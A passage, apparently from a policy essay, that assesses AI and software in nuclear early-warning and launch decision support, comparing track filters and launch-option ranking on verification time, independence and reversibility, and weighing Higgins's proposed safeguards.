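A ranking based on live attack data would reach the president within minutes, too little time for even an expert to verify it by tracing each score back to the sensor data.

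STRATCOM's commander could serve as an independent channel by recommending a response before seeing the software's ranking. If the commander reads the ranking first, the recommendation may only repeat it. Even an independent recommendation would not expose a false track that had misled both the software and the commander.

**Reversibility.** Nobody can cancel a launch order once the missiles have left.

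Software that ranks nuclear launch options therefore fails on all four questions, or on three if strict procedures preserve the commander's independent view.

| Question | Filter that labels tracks | Filter that hides tracks | Software that ranks launch options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | Yes for ordinary launches; none for a large attack | Same | No |
| Verification in time | Usually | Only afterwards | No |
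| Independent channel | Yes | Partly; radar is later | Only if the commander decides first |
| Reversible | Yes | The track can return, the lost time cannot | No |

Software could reasonably suggest protective steps, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft or launching an airborne command post, because these steps can be reversed and officers can compare them with a checklist written in advance. A person should still check the sensors before ordering them, as SAC generally required after June 1980, because an adversary may react to the preparations before anyone reverses them.

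The US–Chinese statement permits all three programs in the table, including the one that fails the test.

### Whether early warning is a low-risk place for AI

The Federation's workshop placed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, and McGuire is even more enthusiastic. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, calls early warning "safety-critical" and considers AI risky there, partly because there is so little data on nuclear conflict to learn from. He still expects AI to help officers assess threats faster and more accurately. The European Leadership Network also lists early warning among the systems whose malfunction could endanger nuclear command.

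Part of the disagreement comes from the type of software. The workshop's participants had rule-based programs in mind and saw more risk once they considered generative AI, so their rating is weak evidence about a machine-learned filter. Their views were also not entirely consistent, because some worried about AI in "real time situational analysis", which fairly describes what fusion software does in a warning centre.

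The harm an early warning error can do depends on how much protection the later steps provide. If officers and other sensors reliably catch mistakes, an error takes up only a few minutes of attention, as roughly happened in 1979 and 1980. If everyone later in the chain works from the same output, several people may approve the error before it reaches the president. Higgins's argument is stronger for software that combines or hides data, because it can remove the evidence those people would need to catch a mistake. The low-risk view is sound for software that labels data and leaves the original in place.

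Higgins proposes three safeguards: independent sources that people can use to check the AI's conclusions, several algorithms trained on different data, and a warning system that still works without AI. The first is the most valuable. Several algorithms would protect against a flaw in one set of training data, but they could all misread the same sunlight if their images came from the same satellite.

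The third safeguard, a manual fallback, is hard to maintain. Suppose a filter removed 80 percent of false tracks and the military reduced the crew to match. If the filter failed, the remaining operators would have five times their usual work, in a task they no longer practised. The written procedures would still include the manual fallback, so reviewers would have to switch the filter off during a busy shift to find out whether the crew could cope.
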